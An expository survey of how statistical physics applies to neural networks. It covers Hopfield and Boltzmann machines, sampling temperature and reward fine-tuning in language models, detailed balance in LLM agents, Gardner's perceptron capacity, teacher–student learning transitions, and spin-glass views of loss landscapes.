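The light between the mirrors also pushes the clouds by up to four thousandths of a millimetre, in directions that depend on the pattern, and this changes the couplings. In simulations, the shift deepens the valley that the system is already entering. Cutting the power of the holding beams to a quarter let the clouds move further and raised the capacity of one network from 14 memories to 25. This is seven times the Hopfield figure and exceeds the limit of 16 for the pseudoinverse rule, a better storage rule than Hebb's.

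The comparison with Hopfield's network is limited because nobody chose the 25 patterns. The positions of the clouds determined the couplings, and the researchers catalogued whatever minima they found. Hopfield considered a physical system a useful memory if one can readily turn any prescribed set of states into its stable states. A user could have picked the Hopfield network's 3.6 patterns, but not the cold atoms' 11.9. The experiment shows that the unreliability of glassy valleys came partly from the random descent and that a different descent can make them dependable, but it does not let a user choose where the valleys are.

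Overload still causes failure when people choose the patterns. Adnkronos' *Il chip che "pensa" con la luce, la rivoluzione della memoria quantistica* reports on an Italian study of photons in optical circuits that behave as a Hopfield network. Beyond a certain number of stored items, the system enters a spin-glass state, which the researchers call a memory blackout. The next step for the cold atoms would be to make the couplings trainable. At present, the clouds return to their original positions when the light goes off. Marsh and colleagues suggest giving the traps additional resting places, so that a cloud that moves during recall would stay in its new position and the change in the couplings would last.

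## The Boltzmann machine and the meaning of temperature

A Hopfield network can only recall what someone has stored in it. Between 1983 and 1985, Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and David Ackley built the *Boltzmann machine*, a network of the same type that learns how often different patterns occur and then produces patterns with the same frequencies. *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI* (Fahlman, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1983) compared it with other parallel designs, and *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) derived its learning rule. Temperature has the same meaning in this machine as in a magnet. In a language model, temperature is a setting that controls how random the output is, and it only partly resembles temperature in physics.

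### Random updates

The three researchers had in mind tasks such as interpreting an image. Each unit stands for a hypothesis about the image, and a positive weight between two units means that their hypotheses support each other. Usually no interpretation satisfies every constraint, so the best one is the state of lowest energy. A Hopfield network stops at the first local minimum it reaches, which is suitable for recalling a memory but not for searching for the best interpretation.

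The units of a Boltzmann machine have the values 1 (on) and 0 (off), and the energy is

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σ bᵢ sᵢ,

where the weights are symmetric and the bias bᵢ sets how readily unit i turns on by itself. The updates are random, as in a Hopfield network above zero temperature: a unit with input hᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + bᵢ turns on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−hᵢ/T)). This lets the network leave a poor minimum. Because a cold network may take very long to find good states, Ackley and colleagues started hot and cooled it gradually. They took this method, simulated annealing, from a 1983 paper by Scott Kirkpatrick, of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, and two colleagues. The update rule is a variant of an algorithm that Nicholas Metropolis and others had published in 1953 for simulating matter.

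At a fixed temperature, the network eventually visits its states with the frequencies given by the Boltzmann distribution. Two states that differ only in unit i have energies that differ by hᵢ, so the Boltzmann distribution makes the "on" state exp(hᵢ/T) times as probable as the "off" state. The update rule makes turning on exp(hᵢ/T) times as probable as turning off. Once the states have their Boltzmann frequencies, the network therefore switches between the two equally often in both directions. This property, which holds for every pair of states, is called *detailed balance*. It keeps the distribution unchanged, and the network approaches this distribution from any starting point because it can get from any state to any other.

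### Hidden units and the learning rule

Some units are *visible*, and the training examples set their values. The others are *hidden*, and the network must learn how to use them. Ackley and colleagues mention a case that requires hidden units, in which an even number of three visible units must be on. The four permitted patterns are 000, 011, 101 and 110. In these patterns each unit is on half the time and each pair is on together a quarter of the time, as with three coin tosses. A network with only pairwise weights between the visible units therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

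Adding one hidden unit solves the problem. The visible units have biases of −5 and weights of −10 to one another, and the hidden unit has a bias of −20 and a weight of 20 to each visible unit. The hidden unit turns on when two or more visible units are on. The lowest energy is 0 for each permitted pattern and 5 for each forbidden one, and at T = 1 the permitted patterns have a combined probability of 98.8 percent.

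Learning means finding such weights automatically. The probability of a visible pattern v is a sum over all states u of the hidden units, so

ln P(v) = ln Σᵤ exp(−E(v,u)/T) − ln Z.

Raising Jᵢⱼ slightly lowers the energy of every state in which units i and j are both on. The first term then grows in proportion to how often both are on while the data hold the visible units at v. The second term, ln Z, grows in proportion to how often both are on when the network runs freely. Averaged over the training examples, the direction that raises the probability of the data fastest is

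ΔJᵢⱼ = ε ( ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ with data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ running freely ),

where ε is a small step size and the angle brackets are averages at equilibrium. The first average is Hebb's rule, which Hopfield also used. The second one subtracts whatever correlations the network already produces by itself, and learning stops when the two agree. Each weight change depends only on the two units that the weight connects, although it improves the fit of the whole network.

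Learning is slow because both averages must be measured at equilibrium. In one test, two groups of four visible units were connected only through two hidden units, and the network had to learn to turn on the same position in both groups. Each learning cycle took 16 annealings, and each annealing gave every free unit about 20 chances to change. The median run needed 110 cycles, or about 35,000 chances per unit, to learn four patterns, and the slowest needed 1,810 cycles. With eight positions and three hidden units, only 16 of 20 runs found a perfect code within 4,000 cycles. The rule also subtracts one noisy estimate from another, so short sampling runs give unreliable weight changes. Ackley and colleagues called the algorithm very slow.

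### Restricted machines and the pretraining of 2006

A *restricted Boltzmann machine* has one visible and one hidden layer, with no connections inside either. When the visible units are fixed, the hidden units do not affect one another, so a single update samples them exactly. The first average in the learning rule therefore needs no annealing, but the free-running average is still hard to compute. In 2002 Hinton proposed starting from a training example, updating the hidden layer, then the visible layer, then the hidden layer again, and using the resulting correlations instead of those at equilibrium. This shortcut does not follow the exact gradient, but it was fast and worked well enough.

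In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh stacked these machines, training the first on the data, the second on the activity of the first's hidden units, and so on. The stack's weights then became the starting weights of a deep network, and *backpropagation* could adjust them further. Backpropagation works backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributes to the error. Deep networks that started from random weights had often trained badly. This pretraining gave them a better start and needed no labelled examples.

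By about 2012, larger data sets, faster processors, better starting weights and simpler nonlinear functions had made backpropagation sufficient on its own. Researchers then dropped the stack of machines, and with it the symmetric weights, the energy function and the free-running phase. Boltzmann machines with several hidden layers had never become simple to train, and in *An Efficient Learning Procedure for Deep Boltzmann Machines*, Salakhutdinov and Hinton needed a different approximation for each of the two averages. Hohm calls today's networks only loosely connected to Boltzmann machines, but traces the core idea of deep learning to the hidden neurons in those machines. The word "pretraining" also survived, and in a language model it means the long first stage of learning to predict text, which involves no Boltzmann machine.

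### Temperature at the output of a language model

A language model ends each step with a score zₖ for every token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

This is the Boltzmann distribution with energy −zₖ. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 it gives the following probabilities.

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
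|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Part of the old learning rule also carries over here. If the second token is the correct one in a training text, the log-probability of that token changes with the three scores at rates of −0.665, 1 − 0.245 = 0.755 and −0.090 at T = 1. Each rate is again the data minus the model's prediction. Computing the prediction no longer requires sampling, because a computer can add up the terms for a whole vocabulary directly.

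The form of the equation alone proves little, since any set of positive probabilities becomes a Boltzmann distribution if we define the energy as −T ln p. In a Boltzmann machine the energy comes first, and the network needs many random updates to reach the distribution. A language model calculates its scores in one pass and draws a token once. Nothing has to settle. (Temperature can also govern the random sampling of a network's weights, which is a separate use of the formula.)

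### One step and the whole text

The analogy fails in a more specific way when the model writes more than one token. If a complete text y is the state and −ln p(y) is its energy, the Boltzmann distribution at temperature T gives the text a probability proportional to p(y)^(1/T). Sampling every token at temperature T does not generally produce this distribution. Karan and Du (2025) prove this in *Reasoning with Sampling* and call the opposite belief a common misconception.

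Suppose a model begins with A 40 percent of the time and B 60 percent. After A the next token is always X, while after B it is X, Y or Z with equal probability. Setting T = 0.5 squares all probabilities and then rescales them to add up to one.

| Text | T = 1 | Whole text at T = 0.5 | Token by token at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX | 0.40 | 0.571 | 0.308 |
| BX, BY, BZ (each) | 0.20 | 0.143 | 0.231 |

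Lowering the temperature of the whole text makes AX more probable, because it is the most probable single text. Lowering it token by token makes AX less probable, because the first step favors B, the more probable first token, regardless of how its probability is later divided among texts. Each step also rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The squared probabilities of the next token add up to 1 after A but only 1/3 after B, so rescaling triples the weight of the B texts. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that, in general, the two distributions agree only if the product of these sums is the same for every text. At T = 1 every sum is 1, so the distributions agree.

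Sampling whole texts from the tempered distribution requires a method like those used for magnets. Karan and Du used the later, general form of the Metropolis algorithm. It picks a random position in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version with a probability that guarantees detailed balance. In tests with small models, this nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and beat it on a programming test, without further training. *Power-SMC* (2026) approximates the same distribution faster by sampling tokens in the ordinary way and correcting with a weight at each step.

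A colder distribution of texts does not always give better answers. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) replaced ordinary samples with samples at an exponent of 4 (a temperature of 1/4) and took a vote among eight of them. Accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 percentage points. This could happen in the example above if the three B texts are different routes to the right answer and AX is wrong. The right answer then has 60 percent of the probability at T = 1 but only 43 percent at T = 0.5. A fixed exponent also affects some problems much more than others. Yang and colleagues show that for exponents α near 1, the distribution moves by about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of ln p(y), which is the variance of the energy. Physicists use the same variance to calculate how much heat a material absorbs as it warms.

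### Fine-tuning with a reward

The Boltzmann distribution does apply to whole texts in one common form of training. After pretraining, developers often adjust a model to earn a high reward r(y), for instance a score that predicts human approval, and penalize it for moving away from the original model p₀. The objective for the new model π is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y)/p₀(y) ).

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. To find the best π, define

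π*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z. Inserting this into the objective cancels p₀ and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y)/π*(y) ).

The first term does not depend on π. The remaining sum is the divergence of π from π*, so J is largest when π equals π*. This optimum is the original probability p₀ times exp(r/β), rescaled, where r is the reward. It is a Boltzmann distribution with energy −r and temperature β, except that the states start with unequal weights p₀. The maximum of J is β ln Z, which is minus the free energy.

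Suppose the original model gives a good answer 10 percent of the time and a bad one 90 percent of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. The optimum gives the good answer 23 percent of the time at β = 1, 45 percent at β = 0.5, and 99.96 percent at β = 0.1. Lowering β also amplifies errors in the reward. If a text's reward is too high by 0.5, then at β = 0.1 its odds relative to any correctly scored text are too high by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148. A text that the original model never produces keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

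The formula also covers the tempered distribution of whole texts. If the reward is the original model's own log-probability, ln p₀(y), the optimum is proportional to p₀(y)^(1 + 1/β), so β = 1 corresponds to T = 0.5. The formula gives this optimum exactly, but training changes the weights in small steps, using a limited number of sampled texts, and may not reach it.

### Detailed balance in agents

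Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied a different setting in *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents*, and report that language models behave like systems in equilibrium there. They gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26), asked for another such word, and used each answer as the next prompt. Each word is a state, and the model has no memory of earlier words. In a second task, several models proposed mathematical formulas to fit a set of data.

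Detailed balance requires π(f)P(g|f) = π(g)P(f|g) for all states f and g, where π is the long-run frequency of a state and P(g|f) the probability of moving from f to g. Equivalently, there is a potential V, which acts as the energy, such that

ln( P(g|f) / P(f|g) ) = V(f) − V(g).

Song and colleagues fitted V to the observed transitions and measured the correlation r between the two sides. For comparison, they repeated the fit after assigning random destinations to the transitions, and again with simulated data that obeyed detailed balance exactly.

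| Task | Pairs tested | r | Random destinations | Exact detailed balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas, several models | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Letters add up to 100, GPT-5 nano | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words with S, Qwen2.5 | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Digits add up to 15, Qwen2.5 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Letter sum divisible by 10, Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
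| Meaningless strings, GPT-5 nano | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Meaningless strings, Qwen2.5 | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The formula task comes close to detailed balance, but the task with meaningless strings clearly does not. Detailed balance can also be tested more directly, without fitting a potential, because it requires the product of the transition probabilities around any closed loop of states to be the same in both directions. In GPT-5 nano's word task, 140 loops of three words met this condition within the measurement error. The other word tasks show at most a tendency towards detailed balance, and the results for two of them are based on very few pairs.

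Most transitions did not enter the test. GPT-5 nano produced 9,473 different transitions between words, and 8,805 of them appeared in only one direction, usually once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from TURKEY to ATTITUDE 3,521 times and never back. Its only two-way transitions were between ATTITUDE and three other words, which had no transitions among themselves. These four words form no loops, so detailed balance holds whatever the transition probabilities are, and Claude's data could not have contradicted the hypothesis.

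Song and colleagues claim more than their data support when they conclude that language models may implicitly learn potential functions instead of sets of rules, and call the result a macroscopic physical law. A model that ignores the prompt and picks each word g with a fixed probability q(g) satisfies detailed balance exactly, with V(g) = −ln q(g), but this potential reflects only how often the model picks each word. Real models do respond to the prompt, but a good fit to a potential cannot by itself show whether a model is moving towards a goal or just picking some words more often than others.

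Detailed balance between an agent's states also does not make the text reversible, because each token depends on all the tokens before it. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (Sagawa, 2026) measures this irreversibility by comparing how probable a text is forwards and backwards. With GPT-2, reversing the text token by token mostly measured broken grammar. Reversing the order of whole sentences tended to give a larger difference for texts that describe causes and effects than for texts without a causal order. The larger model Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern.

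Researchers can also measure a temperature in language models instead of setting one. Zou (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied more than 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. The study's model treats disagreement with other agents as a social pressure that each agent tends to reduce, with some randomness, and the strength of that randomness is a "social temperature". The fitted temperatures were below the critical value, which explains how initially indifferent agents became convinced. Using only the initial opinions, the fitted model was better than the standard alternatives at predicting how individual agents would change their minds, including in groups whose patterns of connections were not used to fit it.

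## Treating the weights as the physical system

In the Hopfield network and the Boltzmann machine, the neurons are the spins and the weights are the couplings between them. In 1987 and 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner instead let the weights vary and treated the stored patterns as the quenched disorder. She found that the best possible weights could store up to 2 random patterns per neuron, compared with 0.138 for the Hebbian weights in Hopfield's network.

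Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, treats the reversed problem as a spin glass. The energy of a set of weights is the number of patterns it fails to store, and the sets follow the Boltzmann distribution. If any sets store every pattern, they are all equally likely at zero temperature. The weights are frustrated because different patterns favour different values.

If the weights need not be symmetric, the problem can be solved for each neuron separately. A pattern is stable if every neuron's input has the same sign as the neuron's value in that pattern. For neuron i, this condition involves only the weights coming into neuron i, so no neuron's condition restricts another's. A network of N neurons then becomes N copies of one problem, as *Neural networks* (2023) explains. Each copy is a *perceptron*, a single neuron that outputs the sign of Σ wᵢxᵢ for inputs xᵢ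 and weights wᵢ. Without symmetry, the patterns are still stable states, but Hopfield's proof that the network settles no longer applies.

### The volume of solutions

Suppose there are P examples, each with N random inputs xᵢᵃ and a label yᵃ of +1 or −1. The weights fit example a if yᵃ Σ wᵢxᵢᵃ is positive. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes none of the answers, so one can require Σ wᵢ² = N, which puts the weights on a sphere. The *Gardner volume* V is the fraction of this sphere on which the weights fit all P examples.

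With two weights, the sphere is a circle. Each example cuts it in half with a line through the centre, and the weights on one side fit the example. Three lines divide the circle into six arcs. All the weights in one arc give the same three answers, and each arc gives a different set. But there are eight ways to label three inputs, so V is zero for two of those labellings. With four examples, there are eight arcs for 16 labellings.

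The same count works for any N, and it gives the capacity without any physics. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits the theorem to several earlier authors and traces its proof to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. Let C(P, N) be the number of regions into which P examples divide the sphere. The boundary of a new example is a sphere with one dimension less. The old boundaries divide it into C(P, N−1) pieces, and each piece cuts one old region in two. Therefore

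C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1).

As Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, shows, repeating this step leads to

C(P, N) = 2 Σ (P−1 choose k), for k from 0 to N−1.

Dividing by 2ᴾ gives the fraction of labellings that a perceptron can produce, which equals the probability that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most N − 1 heads. When P = 2N, the number of tosses is odd and this is the probability of getting fewer heads than tails, which is exactly one half.

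| Examples per weight | 10 weights | 100 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.91 | above 0.9999 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.0008 |

The change at two examples per weight becomes sharper as N grows, as expected of a phase transition. Cover's report, which came before his better-known 1965 paper, confirmed a conjecture that came from experiments with such devices.

### Gardner's calculation

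Cover's count shows whether any weights fit, but not how many do. Every set of weights produces exactly one of the 2ᴾ labellings, so the volumes V of all labellings add up to 1 and their average is 2⁻ᴾ. This average is the same even far above the capacity, where almost every labelling has a volume of zero, so it doesn't describe a typical labelling. The typical case requires the average of log V, as with the partition function of a spin glass, and Gardner computed it with the replica method. The replicas are copies of the weights constrained by the same examples, and the order parameter q is the overlap between two randomly chosen solutions.

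Mézard's version, the *cavity method*, makes the meaning of q clearer. It adds one example to the many that a perceptron already fits. The new example's *stability*, yΣwᵢxᵢ/√N, is positive for weights that fit it. Among the existing solutions, the stability follows a bell curve with variance 1 − q. The centre of this curve, h, varies between new examples, with mean zero and variance q. At q = 0, every new example eliminates half of the solutions. When q is close to 1, the solutions are so similar that most give a new example the same label, so it eliminates either almost none of them or almost all.

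For α examples per weight, the average of ln V, divided by N, is the stationary value over q of

½ ln(1 − q) + q/(2(1 − q)) + α ⟨ ln H(−h/√(1 − q)) ⟩,

where H(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds x, and the angle brackets average over h. The first two terms come from the geometry of the sphere, and the last is the cost of fitting the examples. The capacity is the load at which q reaches 1 and the solutions shrink to a point:

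1. Near q = 1, the sphere contributes about 1/(2(1 − q)), which is much larger than the logarithm.
2. If h is positive, nearly all solutions fit the example and ln H is close to zero. If h is negative, ln H is close to −h²/(2(1 − q)).
3. Half of the examples have a negative h, and they contribute 1/2 to the average of h². The examples therefore contribute about −α/(4(1 − q)) in total.
4. The two contributions cancel at α = 2.

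This agrees with the result Cover reached by counting regions, as *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) notes. A network of 1,000 neurons could thus store about 2,000 random patterns without error, whereas under the Hebbian rule it could store 138, each with a few wrong neurons. The solutions form a convex region, an intersection of half-spheres, so simple algorithms can find a solution. But these algorithms have to go through the patterns repeatedly, while the Hebbian rule uses each pattern only once.

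A pattern that is only just stable is a poor memory, and Mézard cites evidence that a larger stability gives it a larger basin of attraction. Gardner therefore also calculated the capacity when every stability must exceed a margin κ. *Another look at the Gardner problem* (2013) gives her formula, in which 1/α is the average of (z + κ)² over a standard bell curve, counting only values of z above −κ. The capacity falls from 2 at κ = 0 to 0.96 at κ = 0.5 and 0.52 at κ = 1. Cover's count does not cover this case. (Researchers now use calculations of this type to estimate how many facts a transformer can store.)

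### Weights that can only be +1 or −1

If each weight can only be +1 or −1, the simple replica calculation fails. It puts the point where q reaches 1 at α = 4/π ≈ 1.27. *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks* (Lucibello and Malatesta, 2025) explains that this is impossible because N such weights hold only N bits, so they cannot store 1.27N random one-bit labels.

Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, found a different criterion for capacity. As in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, there are finitely many configurations, here sets of weights, so the entropy cannot be negative. The capacity is the value of α at which the entropy reaches zero, about 0.833. Two typical solutions still differ in about 22 percent of their weights at that point, whereas solutions with continuous weights converge to a single point at capacity. Lucibello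 and Malatesta report that mathematicians proved the value of 0.833 only in 2024.

The typical solutions are isolated from one another, and *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* compares the landscape to a golf course, where nothing slopes towards the hole to guide learning. The same paper also describes exponentially rare regions where many solutions lie close together, and algorithms find these regions easily. An average over all solutions misses them because they contain only a tiny share of the solutions. The Gardner volume can therefore correctly indicate whether solutions exist but still be misleading about the ones that training finds.

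### Learning a rule from a teacher

Random labels test memory, since there is no rule to discover. To study learning, physicists let a second perceptron, the *teacher*, label the examples. A *student* perceptron is given only the inputs and labels, and must find weights that reproduce the labels. The teacher's weights always fit, so V never reaches zero, however many examples there are. The important quantity is how close the other solutions are to the teacher's weights.

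Let R be the overlap between teacher and student, (1/N) Σ wᵢ wᵢᵀ, where wᵢᵀ are the teacher's weights. If θ is the angle between the two sets of weights, R = cos θ. The two perceptrons disagree about a random input only if it falls into one of the two wedges between their boundaries, and these wedges fill a fraction θ/π of the space. The *generalization error*, the probability of a wrong answer to a new input, is therefore

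ε = arccos(R)/π.

A student at right angles to the teacher is wrong half the time, as if guessing.

In a typical calculation, the student is chosen at random from all the weights that fit the examples, which makes R equal to q. Lucibello and Malatesta explain that, given the examples, the teacher is statistically another random solution, so a student is on average as far from the teacher as from another student. Solving the replica equations gives the following errors for continuous weights and for weights of ±1.

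| Examples per weight | Error, continuous weights | Error, weights of ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 34% | 31% |
| just below 1.245 | 31% | 26% |
| just above 1.245 | 31% | 0 |
| 2 | 24% | 0 |
| 5 | 12% | 0 |
| 10 | 6% | 0 |

With continuous weights the error falls gradually, and for large α it approaches 0.62/α, so halving it takes twice as many examples. With binary weights the error suddenly drops to zero. Géza Györgyi found this transition in 1990, and *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, 1990) also reported a jump for discrete weights. The transition occurs as the number of examples grows, whereas in grokking a network suddenly starts to generalize late in training on a fixed set of examples.

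### Why the error jumps

With continuous weights, a student can be arbitrarily close to the teacher, and more examples only reduce how much it can differ. A binary student that differs from the teacher must differ by at least one whole weight. If one of 10,000 weights is wrong, the student disagrees with the teacher on about 0.64 percent of inputs. At 1.245 examples per weight, it would make around 79 errors on the 12,450 examples, and the chance of making none is about e⁻⁷⁹. Only 10,000 students have a single wrong weight, so almost certainly none of them fits all the examples.

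Students much further from the teacher make more errors, but there are vastly more of them. The number with overlap R is about exp(N S(R)), where S(R) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) and p = (1 + R)/2 is the fraction of weights they share with the teacher. Each of them gets a random example right with probability 1 − ε. The expected number that fit all the examples is then about

exp( N [ S(R) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π) ] ).

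For small α the exponent is positive over a wide range of R. As α grows, the last students to disappear have an overlap of about 0.7, which means an error of about 25 percent. Once they are gone, only the teacher is left, and the error jumps to zero.

This formula puts the transition at α = 1.448. That is too high because the formula averages the number of students instead of its logarithm, and a few unusual sets of examples dominate that average. The overestimate is still a rigorous bound, because when the expected number of wrong students is close to zero, wrong students almost never exist. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Baum and Lyuu, 1991) proved that 2.082 examples per weight are enough, and *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Lyuu and Rivin) lowered this to 1.448.

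The replica value remained unproved until *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) established the replica formula for a large class of teacher–student problems with random inputs. The paper puts the jump at about 1.249. Its proof gradually transforms the real problem into a simpler one with a known solution and tracks how the free energy changes, without using replicas.

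Even when the examples contain enough information to identify the teacher, a practical algorithm may not find it. Barbier and colleagues analysed approximate message passing, an algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight and is closely related to equations for the average spins in a spin glass. It recovers the teacher perfectly only above 1.493 examples per weight. Between 1.249 and 1.493, the examples almost always determine the teacher, but the algorithm gets stuck at a poor overlap with it, and in 2017 the team knew of no efficient method that did better. Sompolinsky and colleagues had already described a metastable spin-glass state that exists alongside the perfect solution for intermediate numbers of examples. This state resembles supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point because nothing triggers freezing.

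For some rules the gap is wider. Barbier and colleagues also studied a teacher with binary weights that answers +1 when the absolute value of Σ wᵢxᵢ exceeds a threshold. When the threshold makes both answers equally common, one example per weight is enough in principle. That is the minimum possible, because each answer gives one bit and each weight contains one. Message passing needs 1.566 examples per weight. A standard network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, even with far more examples.

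All these students could in principle copy their teacher exactly. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, also considered rules that the student cannot represent. For such rules, the weights can have spin-glass phases, with many minima separated by high barriers. Simple averages over the examples, which worked well for learnable rules, generally gave the wrong shape for the learning curve. Raising the temperature sometimes reduced the error on new examples.

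### Is the loss of a deep network a spin-glass energy?

The perceptron results suggest also treating the loss of a deep network as the energy of a disordered system, though this is only a definition. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014), by Anna Choromanska and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that the loss of an idealized deep network has the same mathematical form as the energy of a known spin glass.

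They considered networks whose neurons output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, known as ReLU networks. The output of such a network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. If there are no bias terms, each path contributes its input value times all the weights along it, provided every neuron on the path is active, and zero otherwise. With H layers of weights, each term contains a product of H weights. As Pei writes it, the loss becomes

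L = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X(i₁,…,i_H) w(i₁) w(i₂) ⋯ w(i_H),

where Λ is the number of weights and the sum runs over all choices of H weights. If the coefficients X are independent random numbers from a bell curve, and the squares of the weights add up to Λ, this is the energy of the *spherical spin glass*. In this relative of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, groups of H spins interact instead of pairs, and each spin can take any real value.

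Getting from the sum over paths to this formula requires several assumptions:

- The input values on different paths are independent. In a real network many paths start from the same input. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 7.84 million paths but only 784 input values.
- Whether a path is active is random and does not depend on the input or the weights.
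- The weights are spread evenly over the paths, so that every combination of H weights occurs equally often. In a real network, a path takes exactly one weight from each layer.
- The squares of the weights have a fixed sum, although ordinary training does not keep it fixed.

The most serious problem is the assumption that the active paths do not depend on the input. If that were true, the output would be a linear function of the input, and a deep network could separate only classes that a perceptron can.

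If the spin-glass formula applied to neural networks, it would explain why the simple method of going downhill works. Mathematicians know how the stationary points of the spherical glass, where the slope is zero in every direction, are arranged. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) summarizes the result that those with few downhill directions lie in bands near the global minimum. In a network with this arrangement, there would nearly always be a way down from a high loss, and the minima where training might stop would be almost as good as the best one. The 2016 paper extended the argument to networks whose connections can skip layers. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended it to neurons other than ReLU, but they called the original assumptions about the network and its data very strong, and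 the other assumptions remain.

### Training compared with a glass

One can also test the claim by observing training directly. Glasses show *aging*, which means that the longer a glass has been cold, the more slowly it changes. In *Comparing Dynamics* (2018), Marco Baity-Jesi and colleagues used methods from the physics of glasses to analyse the training of several deep networks.

Training slowed down, apparently because more and more directions in the space of weights became flat. Once the loss was near zero, the weights drifted along the bottom of the landscape. Like the mean-field models of glasses, the network didn't have to cross barriers on its way down. But the dynamics differed in other respects, and Baity-Jesi and colleagues concluded that the two landscapes have different statistics. A network with too few weights for its task, however, behaved like a typical glass.

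In perceptrons, too, the solutions form one large connected region when the load is low, but near a limit or with an unlearnable rule, the constraints conflict and the landscape can become glassy. Most successful deep networks have plenty of weights. *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* adds that training usually finds a low loss not far from its random starting point, and that weights with a low loss are surprisingly common. The spin-glass picture thus fits small, overloaded networks better than the ones people most wanted to explain.

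A more recent comparison uses the original roles, with neurons as spins and weights as couplings. Galitski, Barney and Winer, in *Neural Networks as Spin Models*, turn a network into a magnet at each stage of its training and calculate the magnet's phases. They prove that an untrained network with independent random weights becomes a layered version of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, with replica symmetry breaking. They then trained two types of network on handwritten digits. In both, a phase with a hidden order quickly replaced the spin glass. The temperature at which this order melts rose as a power of the training time.

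Random weights unsurprisingly give a spin glass, because a spin glass is defined by its random couplings. The change during training is more informative, since it shows that learning replaces disorder in the weights with structure related to the task. But the magnet differs from the network. Its spins influence one another in both directions and fluctuate with temperature, while signals in the network pass through each layer once, without thermal noise. The valleys in the magnet's energy also don't describe the network's loss, so a network may start as a spin glass in this sense and still have a loss that is easy to minimize.

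### Real data are not random

Mézard's more general objection in *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* is that most of these results, like the capacity of a Hopfield network, assume independent random data, while images and texts are highly structured. Using more realistic values for individual inputs does not help much. Lucibello and Malatesta point out that only the mean and variance of each input affect the result when the inputs to a large perceptron are independent. Black and white pixels therefore lead to the same learning curve as bell-curve noise with the same mean and variance. The important differences between random and real data are in how the inputs depend on one another.

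Mézard describes three kinds of structure in data. First, data often have far fewer effective dimensions than input variables. An image of a handwritten digit may have 784 pixels, but judging by the distances between neighbouring images in a standard collection, such images seem to vary in only about 15 independent ways. Second, parts of an input are correlated, often over long distances. To predict the next word of a text, a model may need a definition from several pages earlier, which is why transformers have attention. Third, data are built from parts within parts. A photograph of a lecture hall contains students, who have heads, which have eyes.

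Physicists have responded with random data that contain some of this structure. Sebastian Goldt, Mézard, Krzakala and Zdeborová proposed the *hidden manifold model* in 2020. It draws a small number of random values c, mixes them with a fixed matrix F, and applies a nonlinear function f to each result:

xᵢ = f( Σ Fᵢₖ cₖ / √D ),

where D is the number of hidden values. The data then have N inputs but only D independent sources of variation. When the entries of F are well balanced, the sums that reach the neurons of a perceptron or shallow network follow a bell curve, and the older replica calculations apply again. Mézard notes that this also limits the model. If the data can be replaced by suitably correlated bell-curve noise without changing the result, then the model contains no structure beyond those correlations.

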